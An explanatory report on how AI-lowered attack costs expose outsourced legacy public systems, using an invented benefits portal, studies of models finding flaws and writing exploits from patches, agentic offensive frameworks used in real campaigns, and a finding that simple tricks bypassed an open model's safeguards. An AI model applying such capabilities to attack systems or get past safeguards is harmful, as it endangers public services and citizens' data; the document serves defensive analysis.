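# Cheaper AI-driven attacks and outsourced legacy public systems: who is most exposed and who should pay for repair

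## What is outsourced legacy public infrastructure?

Outsourced legacy public infrastructure is the software and hardware that governments use to pay benefits, collect taxes and keep records, where an outside company built or runs the system and it is now hard to support or change. Hospitals and banks depend on similar systems, whether or not the state owns them. Most of these systems work every day, and the public notices them only when a payment fails or a criminal publishes stolen files.

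Governments spend a large part of their technology budgets on keeping such systems running. The US federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT and cybersecurity, and GAO (2025), the audit office of Congress, reports that about 80% of this goes to operating and maintaining existing systems, old and new. In Britain, *Can government destroy its legacy?* (Trendall, 2022) reports that a study for the government found that legacy technology alone took £2.3 billion of the £4.7 billion spent on technology in 2019.

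### The life of one system

The following example is invented, but each stage of it is common.

In 2012 the labour ministry of a middle-sized country decides to move benefit claims from paper to a web portal. It has no programmers, so it issues a tender, a public invitation for companies to bid for the work. The winner becomes the ministry's supplier, meaning an outside company that builds, hosts or runs a system for a public body, hospital or bank. The tender describes at length what the portal must do on the day it opens, but maintenance gets one page and a price for five years.

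A buyer could ask for more at this point. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US standards institute NIST, suggests asking sellers how many years they will correct security flaws and how quickly, whether an update will interrupt the service, and whether the customer can undo an update that goes wrong. The British medicines regulator, MHRA, advises health bodies to plan for a system's end while they are still buying it. The ministry does not ask these questions or plan for the system's end.

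The portal opens in 2014 and works well. The supplier wrote only the top layer, which includes the pages that claimants see. That layer depends on a commercial database, an operating system, some dozens of free software components and a link to the ministry's much older register of citizens. The supplier then sells the same product to sixty town councils and hosts them all together. This makes it a shared supplier, meaning one whose system serves many institutions, so that one breach reaches them all. Sweden had a real case in August 2025, when criminals attacked Miljödata, which supplies personnel systems to around 80% of the country's municipalities. The attack disrupted some 200 municipal and regional governments, according to ITPro's *Ransomware attack on IT supplier disrupts hundreds of Swedish municipalities*. It also exposed personal data on 1.5 million people, including medical certificates,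 according to Digital Watch's *IMY investigates major ransomware attack on Swedish IT supplier*.

By the time the ministry's maintenance contract ends in 2019, the budget covers little beyond keeping the servers on, so the ministry renews only the hosting. The supplier now charges separately for every change, and the ministry requests very few. At a round table that Trendall reported, an official from a British city council described similar neglect, with services designed for two or three years going unreviewed for eight or ten.

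Then the supplier moves its developers to newer contracts and the ministry's project manager retires. Nobody left can explain why the code treats widows' pensions differently from other claims, or what would break if somebody changed it.

In 2022 the maker of the database stops supporting the version the portal uses. A newer version exists, but the portal would need rewriting to run on it. The portal still pays benefits, but it is now a legacy system by almost anyone's definition: software or hardware still in use although its maker no longer supports it or its owner can no longer easily change it.

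Governments differ on when a system becomes legacy. Australian Government Architecture's *Managing the risks of legacy IT* requires a product to be at the end of its life or out of support, and also to meet a further condition, such as being impractical to update or no longer cost-effective. The portal would qualify in 2022, when its database went out of support. The British government's *Updated Definition of Legacy IT* (2026) starts from unacceptable burden or risk and gives seven criteria, any one of which is enough. They include a lapsed contract with no suitable replacement, a shortage of people with the right skills, and reliance on another legacy system. By that test the portal probably became legacy in 2019, or on the day it opened if the old citizens' register it relied on was already legacy.

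### From a flaw to a harm

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its settings that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. (The *Advent Glossary* (2018), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also includes weak processes.) For example, the portal might have a flaw in the page where claimants upload documents that, under certain conditions, lets a stranger read other people's files. The flaw may exist for years without harming anyone.

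A flaw can lead to harm only after someone finds it, whether that is a tester at the supplier, an independent researcher or a criminal. The flaw is a zero-day while no fix exists. An owner who has not heard of it can only limit in advance how far an intruder would get.

Somebody must also make an exploit, a working method of using a vulnerability. This used to take expert labour. According to ENISA (2026), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, that labour was slow enough to give defenders a "grace period" between the discovery of a flaw and its use.

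Whoever maintains the faulty code can meanwhile write a patch, a change to software that removes a vulnerability. Once the patch is out, the flaw becomes a known vulnerability, meaning a published flaw with a fix that many owners have not installed. Souppaya and Scarfone note that the risk usually rises when a flaw becomes public, because more attackers then start writing exploits for it. The patch itself can guide them, since they can compare the software before and after the change to find the flaw. An owner who cannot install the patch is therefore in more danger than before it came out. Attackers can also have exploits before a patch is released, and the organisations that ENISA consulted think this is likely.

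Installing a patch is often the slowest step. The owner may have to wait for a planned interruption, test the patch, update other software that depends on the patched part, or deal with more urgent patches first. Delays can compound, because a new patch may not work until the owner has installed all the earlier ones. Rushing is also risky. A patch that breaks the portal on the day benefits are due harms claimants, and officials will get the blame in a way they might not for a criminal's attack. ENISA uses the term "Authority Gap" for the time that committees take to approve a change while an automated attack needs only minutes.

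If an attacker exploits the flaw before the portal is patched, they can copy the files or use them to defraud claimants. Patching afterwards blocks that way in but does not remove an attacker who is already inside. For this reason, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, has ordered federal agencies to check, in certain cases, whether an intruder got into a system before it was patched.

In the invented case, control over these steps is spread as follows.

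| Step | Who controls it | What the ministry can do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Anyone who can reach the portal or get hold of its components | Pay for tests, though without the source code its testers see less than the supplier's |
| Making an exploit | The attacker | Nothing directly |
| Writing a patch | The supplier for the portal's own code; the database maker for the database | Ask for one, and pay extra now that the contract has lapsed |
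| Installing the patch | The supplier, which runs the servers | Agree to an interruption, and ask for proof that the patch is on |
| Breach | The attacker picks the moment; the supplier sees the first signs | Warn claimants and find another way to pay them |

If the ministry had built and hosted the portal itself, it could have written and installed patches for the portal's own code without anyone else's approval. It would still have depended on the database's maker for database patches.

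The American rules of 2026 show the split in practice. CISA's directive of 10 June requires federal agencies to fix their riskiest vulnerabilities quickly. Agencies must rank vulnerabilities by whether the system faces the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate its use, and how much control it gives them. Many of these systems run on suppliers' computers. On 16 June FedRAMP (2026), the programme that vets cloud services for the US government, announced that it would make its own matching rules mandatory by 7 December. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, by the law firm Wiley, notes that CISA's guidance does not deal with vulnerabilities for which no patch is available. The portal's database has had no patches available since 2022.

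The portal needs repair in a wider sense, which means making a system safe again by patching, replacing, isolating or retiring it. Security agencies increasingly press for replacement. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled "Vulnerability Patch Wave"* quotes Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC as saying that organisations must replace unsupported technology or bring it back into support, especially where outsiders can reach it. Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* reports that CISA has given US agencies a year to replace devices at the edge of their networks whose support has already ended.

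A technician can swap a network device, but replacing the portal means another tender and probably some years of work. Until then, the ministry can pay somebody to isolate the database behind stricter barriers and watch for intruders. ENISA says that such measures reduce the risk and that legacy systems are not necessarily indefensible. But the portal can't be fully isolated, because the claims page must stay open to the public. The ministry could also retire the portal and go back to paper, though few ministers would choose that. Doing nothing is also a response to the risk because, as Souppaya and Scarfone observe, an organisation that uses software accepts its risk by default.

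### Old, outsourced and badly maintained

The portal is old, outsourced and badly maintained. A system can have any one of these properties without the others, though people tend to treat them as one complaint.

VACOLS, the system that tracks appeals over benefits at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, was old but neither outsourced nor neglected. In Logic Magazine's *Jed Wagner on Being the Sole Maintainer of the Veterans Appeals System* (2020), Wagner describes starting it in the 1980s as a part-time contractor, joining the department's staff, moving the system to new machines and a new database in the early 1990s, and adding to it ever since. By 2020 it had about 17,000 users and had had very little downtime. This is Wagner's own account, and it concerns reliability more than security. An obvious weakness was that one person close to retirement held most of the knowledge. But he maintained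 the system and could change it within weeks when the rules changed. British officials at Trendall's round table suggested calling such technology "heritage" to distinguish it from legacy.

Outsourcing can improve maintenance. A small public body that rents up-to-date software from a competent company may be much safer than one that runs its own server with two overworked technicians. Souppaya and Scarfone recommend managed services over self-run software where feasible. Miljödata's breach was so wide because many customers relied on the same supplier, but that concentration also lets a good supplier protect hundreds of councils with one patch.

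A system can also be badly maintained when it is neither old nor outsourced. An agency's own staff may build an application, move on to the next project and leave it unmaintained. One participant at the round table warned that a new product that nobody checks, because it is not yet twenty years old, becomes legacy "very, very quickly".

American auditors also count these things separately. Of the 11 federal legacy systems that GAO judged most in need of modernisation, eight used outdated programming languages, four had unsupported hardware or software, and seven were running with known cybersecurity vulnerabilities. At least three of those seven must therefore have had vulnerabilities even though all their hardware and software was still supported, so a search for expired support dates alone would have missed them.

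Outsourcing does the most damage when the system is also neglected. A ministry that has neglected its own software can start maintaining it again with money and a few good hires. The ministry with the outsourced portal would first need the code, the right to change it, and the cooperation of a supplier that has sixty other customers and no contract to maintain the portal.

AI makes vulnerabilities easier to find and exploits quicker to write. Melissa Hathaway, a former White House adviser on cybersecurity, argues that AI is changing the balance between discovering flaws and repairing them, and lists unsupported legacy systems among the growing risks (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*). Defenders can use the same tools. The database maker can search its current version for flaws, correct them and send patches to every customer whose version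 it still supports. The ministry could have the portal searched too, but it has neither the staff nor the code to correct the flaws that turn up.

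## Which attack costs has AI lowered, and by how much?

An attacker who wants the files in the ministry's portal must pay for up to four jobs: finding a flaw, turning it into an exploit, finding systems that have the flaw, and breaking in and copying the files. An attacker who uses a known flaw can skip the first job, and one with a stolen password can skip the first two. AI has made all four cheaper. Researchers have measured what the first two now cost. Most of the evidence on the other two comes from security agencies, which describe real intrusions but give no prices.

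### Finding a flaw

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to a limited group of companies and software maintainers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe using it to search widely used free software for security flaws. They ran many copies of the model at once, each starting on a different file, and used another copy to discard trivial reports. People hardly intervened after the first instruction.

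The oldest flaw was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It was 27 years old and let an outsider crash a machine over the network. In FFmpeg, which nearly every major video service uses, the model found a flaw that reviewers and automated tests had missed for 16 years, though it would be hard to exploit. For FreeBSD, another operating system, the model also wrote an exploit that gives an outsider full control of a server.

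Carlini and colleagues made a thousand runs on OpenBSD, at a total cost of nearly $20,000. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but they could not have known beforehand which run would succeed. Someone with $50 could have paid for only a few runs and would almost certainly have missed the flaw. The $20,000 also bought several dozen less serious findings. If there were forty, the average cost was about $500 per finding.

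These figures cover only computing. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, add the labour of checking what a model reports:

cost per confirmed flaw = (cost of generating reports + cost of checking them) ÷ (number of reports × share that are genuine)

The cost of each confirmed flaw depends partly on how many reports are genuine. Suppose that forty reports cost $20,000 to generate, and that an expert who charges $100 an hour needs ten hours to check each one (the checking figures are invented). The total is $60,000, or $2,000 per confirmed flaw if thirty reports are genuine and $6,000 if only ten are. Anthropic's reports seem to have been good. Contractors who checked 198 of them agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Software can also automatically confirm the type of flaw that Carlini and colleagues mostly looked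 for, which keeps checking cheap. Flaws in the rules of a benefits system, such as one that shows a claimant somebody else's file, are harder to confirm this way.

It is hard to say how much cheaper this is than a search by people, since people had worked on OpenBSD's code for 27 years without finding the flaw. The change in volume is easier to see. Pesoli and colleagues note that an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser over two weeks. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, later credited Mythos Preview with 271 of the bugs fixed in a single version. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives equal weight to its engineers' better methods of steering models and filtering the results. By the autumn, other software makers were dealing with similar numbers. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months,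 warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of Britain's NCSC as saying that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month.

Most of these results come from open-source code. The portal's own code is private, so an outsider would have less to work with. But the portal also uses open-source components, and a flaw in one of them stays in the portal until the supplier updates that component.

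### Turning a flaw into an exploit

Exploits were still expensive at the start of 2026. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on having Opus 4.6 write exploits for Firefox flaws it had already found. Several hundred attempts produced two exploits, which worked only because the testers had switched off some of the browser's protections. Finding a flaw then cost about a tenth as much as exploiting it. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the test with Mythos Preview, the model produced a working exploit 181 times.

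Exploits made from patches matter more for legacy systems, because their owners are often slow to patch or can't patch at all. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave Anthropic's models recent patches for Firefox and Windows and asked for exploits of the flaws that the patches corrected. For Windows, the models had no source code, only the finished program before and after the change. The research group Epoch AI then ran a similar test with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that the model started from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. An attacker could have stolen files and saved passwords from a person who merely opened a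 web page.

| Test | Starting point | Computing cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with Opus 4.6 | Firefox flaws the model had found | About $4,000 | 2 exploits, with some protections off |
| Xiao and colleagues, with Mythos Preview | 21 Windows patches | $15,700 | 8 exploits |
| Ament and colleagues, with GLM-5.3 | Unshipped fixes for six Firefox releases | About $1,000 per exploit | Exploits for all six |

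The price per exploit was about $2,000 in both of Anthropic's tests, but the Windows test was much harder. The Windows exploits gave full control only to someone who already had an ordinary account on the machine, so an attacker would need another way in first.

Some targets are still expensive to attack. According to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch's test, the same approach failed against Google Chrome after about $100,000 of spending. None of these tests targeted a neglected public system. Browser makers have spent years adding protections that older software often lacks, which suggests an exploit for the portal would cost less than one for Firefox. However, the portal's code is private, which would raise the cost.

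### Hours instead of weeks

An owner can install a patch safely until the first exploit appears. Xiao and colleagues collected some older figures for how long that takes. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it. In 2023, a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in widely used network equipment, took about two weeks to appear. When the security company Mandiant examined 25 such vulnerabilities in 2020, 16 had taken a month or more to exploit.

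In the Firefox part of one test, Mythos Preview wrote its first exploit in just under an hour and had written eight after about 12 hours. Mozilla had published the fix for the flaw used in the first exploit 18 days before it released the version of Firefox containing that fix. GLM-5.3 took 12 to 48 hours per exploit, according to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости*, and each time it also had to find an unpublished flaw to get past the browser's last barrier. Even a well-run organisation takes longer than this to install patches. Xiao and colleagues note that Microsoft's automatic patching service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's devices, and forces a restart only on day 11.

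These times cover only writing an exploit in a laboratory. Criminals must also choose targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, so their first attack will come later. Martin reported in early November that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws that software makers were fixing. Four weeks later, several incident-response firms, which contain breaches and restore service, told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier, according to Greig (2026) in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*. Those figures include all breaches, so AI-written exploits may account for only a small part of the increase.

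Faster patching would not help with the portal's unsupported database. Attackers can still use patches for newer versions to find flaws that the old version shares.

### Finding exposed systems

Before AI, attackers could already scan cheaply for popular products with known vulnerabilities, but a person had to study a one-off system. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) reports an argument by Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, that most organisations used to be protected because skilled attackers had limited time and spent it on valuable targets, so everyone else faced only automatic scanners. Roth argues that AI agents make it cheap enough to study an ordinary organisation's custom applications, forgotten web addresses and old code, so being obscure no longer helps.

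This is an expert's reasoning, not a measurement, but official observations fit it. The NCSC says that a forgotten key which might once have gone unnoticed for years "can be found in minutes". The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) warns in *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* that the new tools can select targets by what is exposed and vulnerable, which puts organisations of all sizes at greater risk. Obscurity used to protect systems like the portal, because only one ministry and sixty councils use the product and few criminals would have spent a week learning how it works.

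### The labour of an intrusion

Much of an intrusion is routine work, such as trying passwords, exploring a network and looking for accounts with more access. An agentic offensive framework is software that uses AI agents to do this work with little human direction. Attackers have adopted some frameworks that developers built for security testers.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the cost of this kind of work on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. At an illustrative rate of $100 an hour, that would cost $2,000. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one long run cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model.

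But like the $50 for the OpenBSD run, these prices are for an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. GLM-5.2 stalled after about the eleventh step, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did less well. AISI also made a fairer comparison, using short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro could both solve every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, so a real intrusion would be harder. Models have improved since that test. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that by 1 December two models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, in which the testers had planted no flaws.

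Real attackers were using such frameworks on a large scale by the autumn of 2026. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated 30 November, says the agency has responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA declined to tell Greig how many federal agencies the attackers had breached. According to CISA, the frameworks let attackers work faster, reach more organisations and try more ways in, but do not change their techniques or the vulnerabilities they target.

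Britain's NCSC had come to the same view a week earlier in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The agency found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It had seen a marked rise in AI-driven attacks since September and attributed their low cost to free frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. It thinks standard good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. An older NCSC forecast had expected AI to increase attacks on unpatched systems by 2027. Attackers may already be using AI to find new weaknesses too. Greig mentions an Amazon report that Chinese hackers had allegedly used one framework, Cairn, to discover a zero-day during a real campaign.

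The best-known figure for attack speed comes from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026), which describes cases in which an attacker went from selecting a target to holding privileged access to its cloud systems in less than three hours. All of these cases come from one campaign, in which a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 used the ARTEX framework against hundreds of organisations. The bulletin reports this speed only "in some cases", so it is not typical. People still chose the targets and supervised the operation. Even so, many organisations need more than three hours to decide whether to take a system offline.

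ARTEX will be hard to withdraw. Its developer stopped publishing the code on 8 October, but by then people had copied it more than 12,000 times, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security.

The frameworks generate a lot of suspicious traffic, and the Canadian agency says that "sophisticated cyber defenders" can detect much of it for now. The ministry is not such a defender, and it pays its supplier only for hosting.

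### How soon open-weight models catch up

A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. It loses those options once it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the model, because anyone can then run their own copy and remove its safeguards. The time open models take to catch up with the best closed ones is therefore a rough measure of how long defenders have to prepare.

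AISI estimated in the summer of 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months. The two groups used different tests, so the higher figure doesn't show that the gap has widened.

The case of GLM-5.3 suggests that the delay can be shorter for a particular skill. The model came out in August, four months after Mythos Preview was announced. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could also build complete exploits on its own, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open models look dangerous. Epoch's Firefox exploits are independent evidence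 on the main point, though they do not show that GLM-5.3 is as capable as Mythos Preview.

Six months is enough time to install a backlog of patches, if the patches exist and someone has the authority to install them, but not enough to replace the portal.

### Does cheap discovery lead to more harm?

Pesoli and colleagues doubt that making flaws cheaper to find directly lowers the cost of attacks. They use the word "bugonomics" for the economics of finding, proving and fixing flaws, and they object to counting every reported bug as a usable attack. A report may be wrong, a genuine flaw may be impossible to exploit, and an exploit that works in a test may fail against a defended system. Buyers pay for exploits that work. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for exclusive, working ways of breaking into an iPhone. Earlier tools that find crashes automatically also made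 some flaws much cheaper to discover, but high-end exploits stayed expensive.

Pesoli and colleagues also argue that attackers have other ways in, many of them cheaper than developing a new exploit. They cite the 2025 editions of two annual breach surveys. In Verizon's, 20% of breaches began with the exploitation of a vulnerability, 22% with the abuse of credentials such as stolen passwords, and 16% with phishing (tricking people with fake messages). Mandiant's put exploitation at 33%, stolen credentials at 16% and email phishing at 14%, counting only breaches that its own staff investigated and whose starting point they could identify. Both surveys cover breaches from before Mythos Preview and the frameworks of 2026, so they can't show what AI has changed. But most breaches in both surveys began in some other way than exploitation, and cheaper exploits would not have directly affected those.

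This is a good argument against expecting new zero-days to increase in proportion to the number of flaws that models find. It is weaker for the other attack costs. If attackers prefer the easiest way in, it matters a great deal that AI has also made the easy methods easier: turning published patches into exploits, trying passwords and searching for forgotten systems. CISA, the NCSC and the Canadian agency all describe attackers doing more of what already worked.

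Pesoli and colleagues expect the main shortage will be of people who can check reports, write patches and release them. Large software makers are completing much of this work, as the Linux figures show. But each patch they release adds to the number their customers have to install.

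## Why would cheaper attacks hurt some defenders more than others?

A criminal who attacks for money needs the attacks to bring in more, on average, than they cost. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, adds that the average must include the attacks that fail, and that the cost must include finding suitable victims and turning access into money. For a single target the rule becomes:

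an attack pays if chance of success × gain > cost

The following table applies the rule to three invented targets.

| Target | Chance of success | Gain from success | Expected gain | Profit if an attack costs $50,000 | Profit if it costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | 2% | $5 million | $100,000 | $50,000 | $95,000 |
| Ministry | 15% | $200,000 | $30,000 | −$20,000 | $25,000 |
| Clinic | 30% | $20,000 | $6,000 | −$44,000 | $1,000 |

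When an attack costs $50,000, only the bank is worth attacking, although it has by far the best defences. All three are worth attacking at $5,000. The bank was already a target, so its position has changed little. The ministry and the clinic relied on attacks being expensive, and they have lost that protection.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, apply similar reasoning to software. They calculate an attacker's return as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and writing an exploit. Criminals have mostly ignored little-used programs because the cost of an exploit doesn't fall in proportion to the number of users. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but more than a thousandth as much.

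If 50 clinics like the one in the table use the same supplier, and one breach of the supplier reaches them all, the expected gain is 30% × 50 × $20,000, or $300,000. Even at the old cost of $50,000, the attacker expects to make $250,000, five times the profit from the bank. The shared supplier was therefore the best target even before costs fell, and it exposed clinics that nobody would have attacked individually.

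This result assumes that the supplier is as easy to breach as a clinic, and that the attacker can collect from all fifty clinics. But a supplier with fifty paying customers can afford better security than any one of them. At the old attack cost, it could make attacks unprofitable by cutting their chance of success from 30% to below 5%, but if an attack costs $5,000, it would have to cut that chance to below 0.5%.

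### The limit on attackers' time

Attackers do not carry out every profitable attack. Herley notes that the internet had two billion users and far fewer attackers. Even two million attackers would have had a thousand users each to target. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), there are also tens of millions of small and medium-sized businesses worldwide, many of them slow to patch, and no sign that attackers will run out of victims.

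Suppose a gang has enough skilled people for ten attacks a year, and there are more than ten banks. At the new cost of $5,000, attacking a clinic makes a profit of $1,000, but the gang could use the same time to attack a bank for a profit of $95,000. It will therefore attack ten banks, and the cheaper tools will raise its profits without putting the clinic in any more danger. The clinic is in danger only once labour is also cheap enough for the gang to run thousands of attacks and run out of more profitable targets.

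The effect on a defender therefore depends on which of the attacker's costs fall. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the slow and expensive part of a ransomware attack is the hands-on work inside the network, such as moving between machines and locating backups. Criminals had already automated the copying and encrypting of files. Agentic offensive frameworks now do much of the hands-on work, so they matter more to the clinic than a cheaper exploit would.

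Choosing victims takes labour too. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley argues that an attacker who works on each victim separately must pick victims of above-average value, and must be able to recognise them from outside. Recognising them is hard when they are rare. If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to break even, they must find an outward sign that is 500 times more common among good targets than among the rest. Without such a sign, the attacker loses money, so many badly defended organisations escape attack.

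Cheap attempts relax this condition. An attacker who can accept one success in 2,000 attempts needs a sign that is only five times more common. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about skill, arguing that AI agents do not have to be expert hackers because an attacker who can try thousands of targets at almost no extra cost can tolerate failing at most of them.

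### Exposed days

Defenders also differ in how long they leave a known vulnerability open. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, gives a formula for this. Counting both times from the day a patch comes out, it is:

exposed days = patching time − exploitation time (or zero, if the patch is installed first)

Suppose that AI cuts the time needed to produce a working exploit from 30 days to one.

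| Defender | Exposed days when an exploit takes 30 days | Exposed days when it takes 1 day | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches in 7 days | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Patches in 200 days | 170 | 199 | 29 |

Faster exploits add more days of exposure for the slow defender than for the fast one, but the fast defender loses all its protection. Since the slow defender's exposure has risen by only 17%, one could conclude that it had little protection to lose and that careful organisations are the main victims.

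That would be right if the number of attacks stayed the same. But if attempts against a typical organisation also rise from one to ten per hundred days, the slow defender faces about 20 attempts while exposed, up from 1.7, and the fast defender faces 0.6, up from none. The fast defender can also undo most of its added exposure by patching in two days instead of seven, which leaves it one exposed day. If the slow defender also patches five days sooner, it still has 194 exposed days.

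A 200-day delay in patching is not unusual. *CyberBinGym* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can build exploits from patches without source code, cites earlier studies in which even critical systems stayed unpatched for months to years. Software that nobody supports, such as the database under the ministry's portal, stays unpatched indefinitely.

Some of the delay in getting security fixes is beyond the customer's control. *Aftershock* (2026) tracked fixes from the Linux kernel, the core of the Android operating system, to phones. Most of the delay came between Android's common version of the kernel and the update for Google's own Pixel phones. Someone who installs every update on the day it arrives is still exposed throughout that delay.

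Measuring exploitation time is harder. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reproduces data from a public tracker, the Zero Day Clock, in which the median time to exploit was zero for flaws exploited in 2025. For at least half of those flaws, somebody recorded an attack no later than the day of disclosure, so no patching schedule would have been fast enough. The median excludes flaws that nobody exploited, and *Certifying Ghosts* cautions that the data do not prove AI caused the decline in time to exploit. The dates are also rough. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) found that the recorded date of exploitation is often just the day a catalogue listed the flaw.

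Patching can slow down as exploitation speeds up. Faghani models repair as a queue that keeps growing unless staff can fix flaws faster than they arrive. For example, a hospital might receive 15 patches a month and be able to install 20. If AI doubled the number of flaws that software makers find and fix, the hospital would receive 30 patches a month and have a backlog of 120 after a year. A bank that can install 100 a month would still keep up easily. Faghani also assumes that overloaded staff get worse at picking out the urgent patches. In his simulations, intrusions did more damage in networks with a few heavily connected hubs, and a shared supplier is such a hub. The model uses assumed values, not measurements of real organisations.

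*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) reaches a similar result with different mathematics. It finds that a small change in the speed of attack, discovery or patching can greatly increase the expected number of exploits when a system is close to the point where defenders lose control. An organisation with no spare capacity is already close to that point.

### Trailing-edge organisations

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, combine the economics of attack with the problem of slow patching. They focus on trailing-edge organisations, which adopt new defences late because they lack money, staff or control over their systems. Such organisations are common. In a British government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides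 a password.

They argue that these organisations have survived because most stages of an attack needed a skilled person, and few people had the skills. Many of those people could earn a good living legally, and some who did attack went to prison. A company could therefore neglect security for years without suffering for it, and each quiet year seemed to justify the small budget.

Murphy and Stone expect AI to weaken all three limits. Agents replace much of the labour, and a beginner can do the rest with a model's help. AI may also remove the habits and reused tools that investigators use to recognise an attacker, so fewer people would fear arrest. Attacks then reach organisations that set their budgets on the assumption that they weren't worth attacking.

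These organisations can't catch up quickly. Companies tend to raise security spending after a breach, but if many suffer breaches at once, they will all try to hire the same few specialists. Replacing old systems takes months or years, even with enough funding.

Murphy and Stone's main example is Equifax, an American credit agency that had a security chief, a staffed IT department and regular audits. One audit had found eight deficiencies in its patching and recommended automated tools and a full inventory of systems. Equifax had not done this by March 2017, when a patch came out for a free software component it used. Its staff patched the systems they knew about within days but missed an old web application. Attackers got in through that application in May and took records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took about two and a half months to notice the intrusion. So an organisation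 can be trailing-edge without being poor, and a ministry in a rich country is in the same position if it does not know what software it runs.

A careful organisation can also be left exposed while it waits for its supplier to fix a flaw. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library. Many websites upgraded quickly, but owners of products such as industrial control systems had to wait weeks for each manufacturer to build and test an update. Products whose manufacturers had gone out of business never received one.

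Murphy and Stone infer that skilled attackers were scarce largely from the number of neglected organisations that escaped attack, but attackers may instead have held back to avoid provoking governments. Murphy and Stone reply that restraint is harder to keep up when many more people can attack, and that attackers misjudge the damage anyway, as the gang that hit the Colonial fuel pipeline in 2021 said it had. Their prediction about anonymity has not clearly come true, because in 2026 investigators still attributed the ARTEX campaign to a known Chinese group.

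### When both sides invest more

Defenders can use AI to search for flaws too, so cheaper discovery need not favour attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model a contest in which an attacker and a defender search the same software independently. The attacker can use only those flaws that the defender has not found:

flaws only the attacker holds = flaws the attacker finds × share of all flaws that the defender has missed

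Suppose the software has 100 flaws and both sides improve at the same rate. The last column shows the formula's result for a defender that removes no flaws.

| Flaws the attacker finds | Attacker's usable flaws if the defender finds and fixes as many | Attacker's usable flaws if the defender fixes none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 90 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |

When the attacker and defender have each found only a few flaws, those flaws are mostly different, so more searching by both sides helps the attacker. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, few are left that only the attacker knows about, and further searching helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling and find it in ground invasions as well. An army can go around a wall that covers half a border, so extending the wall along the whole border much more than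 doubles its value.

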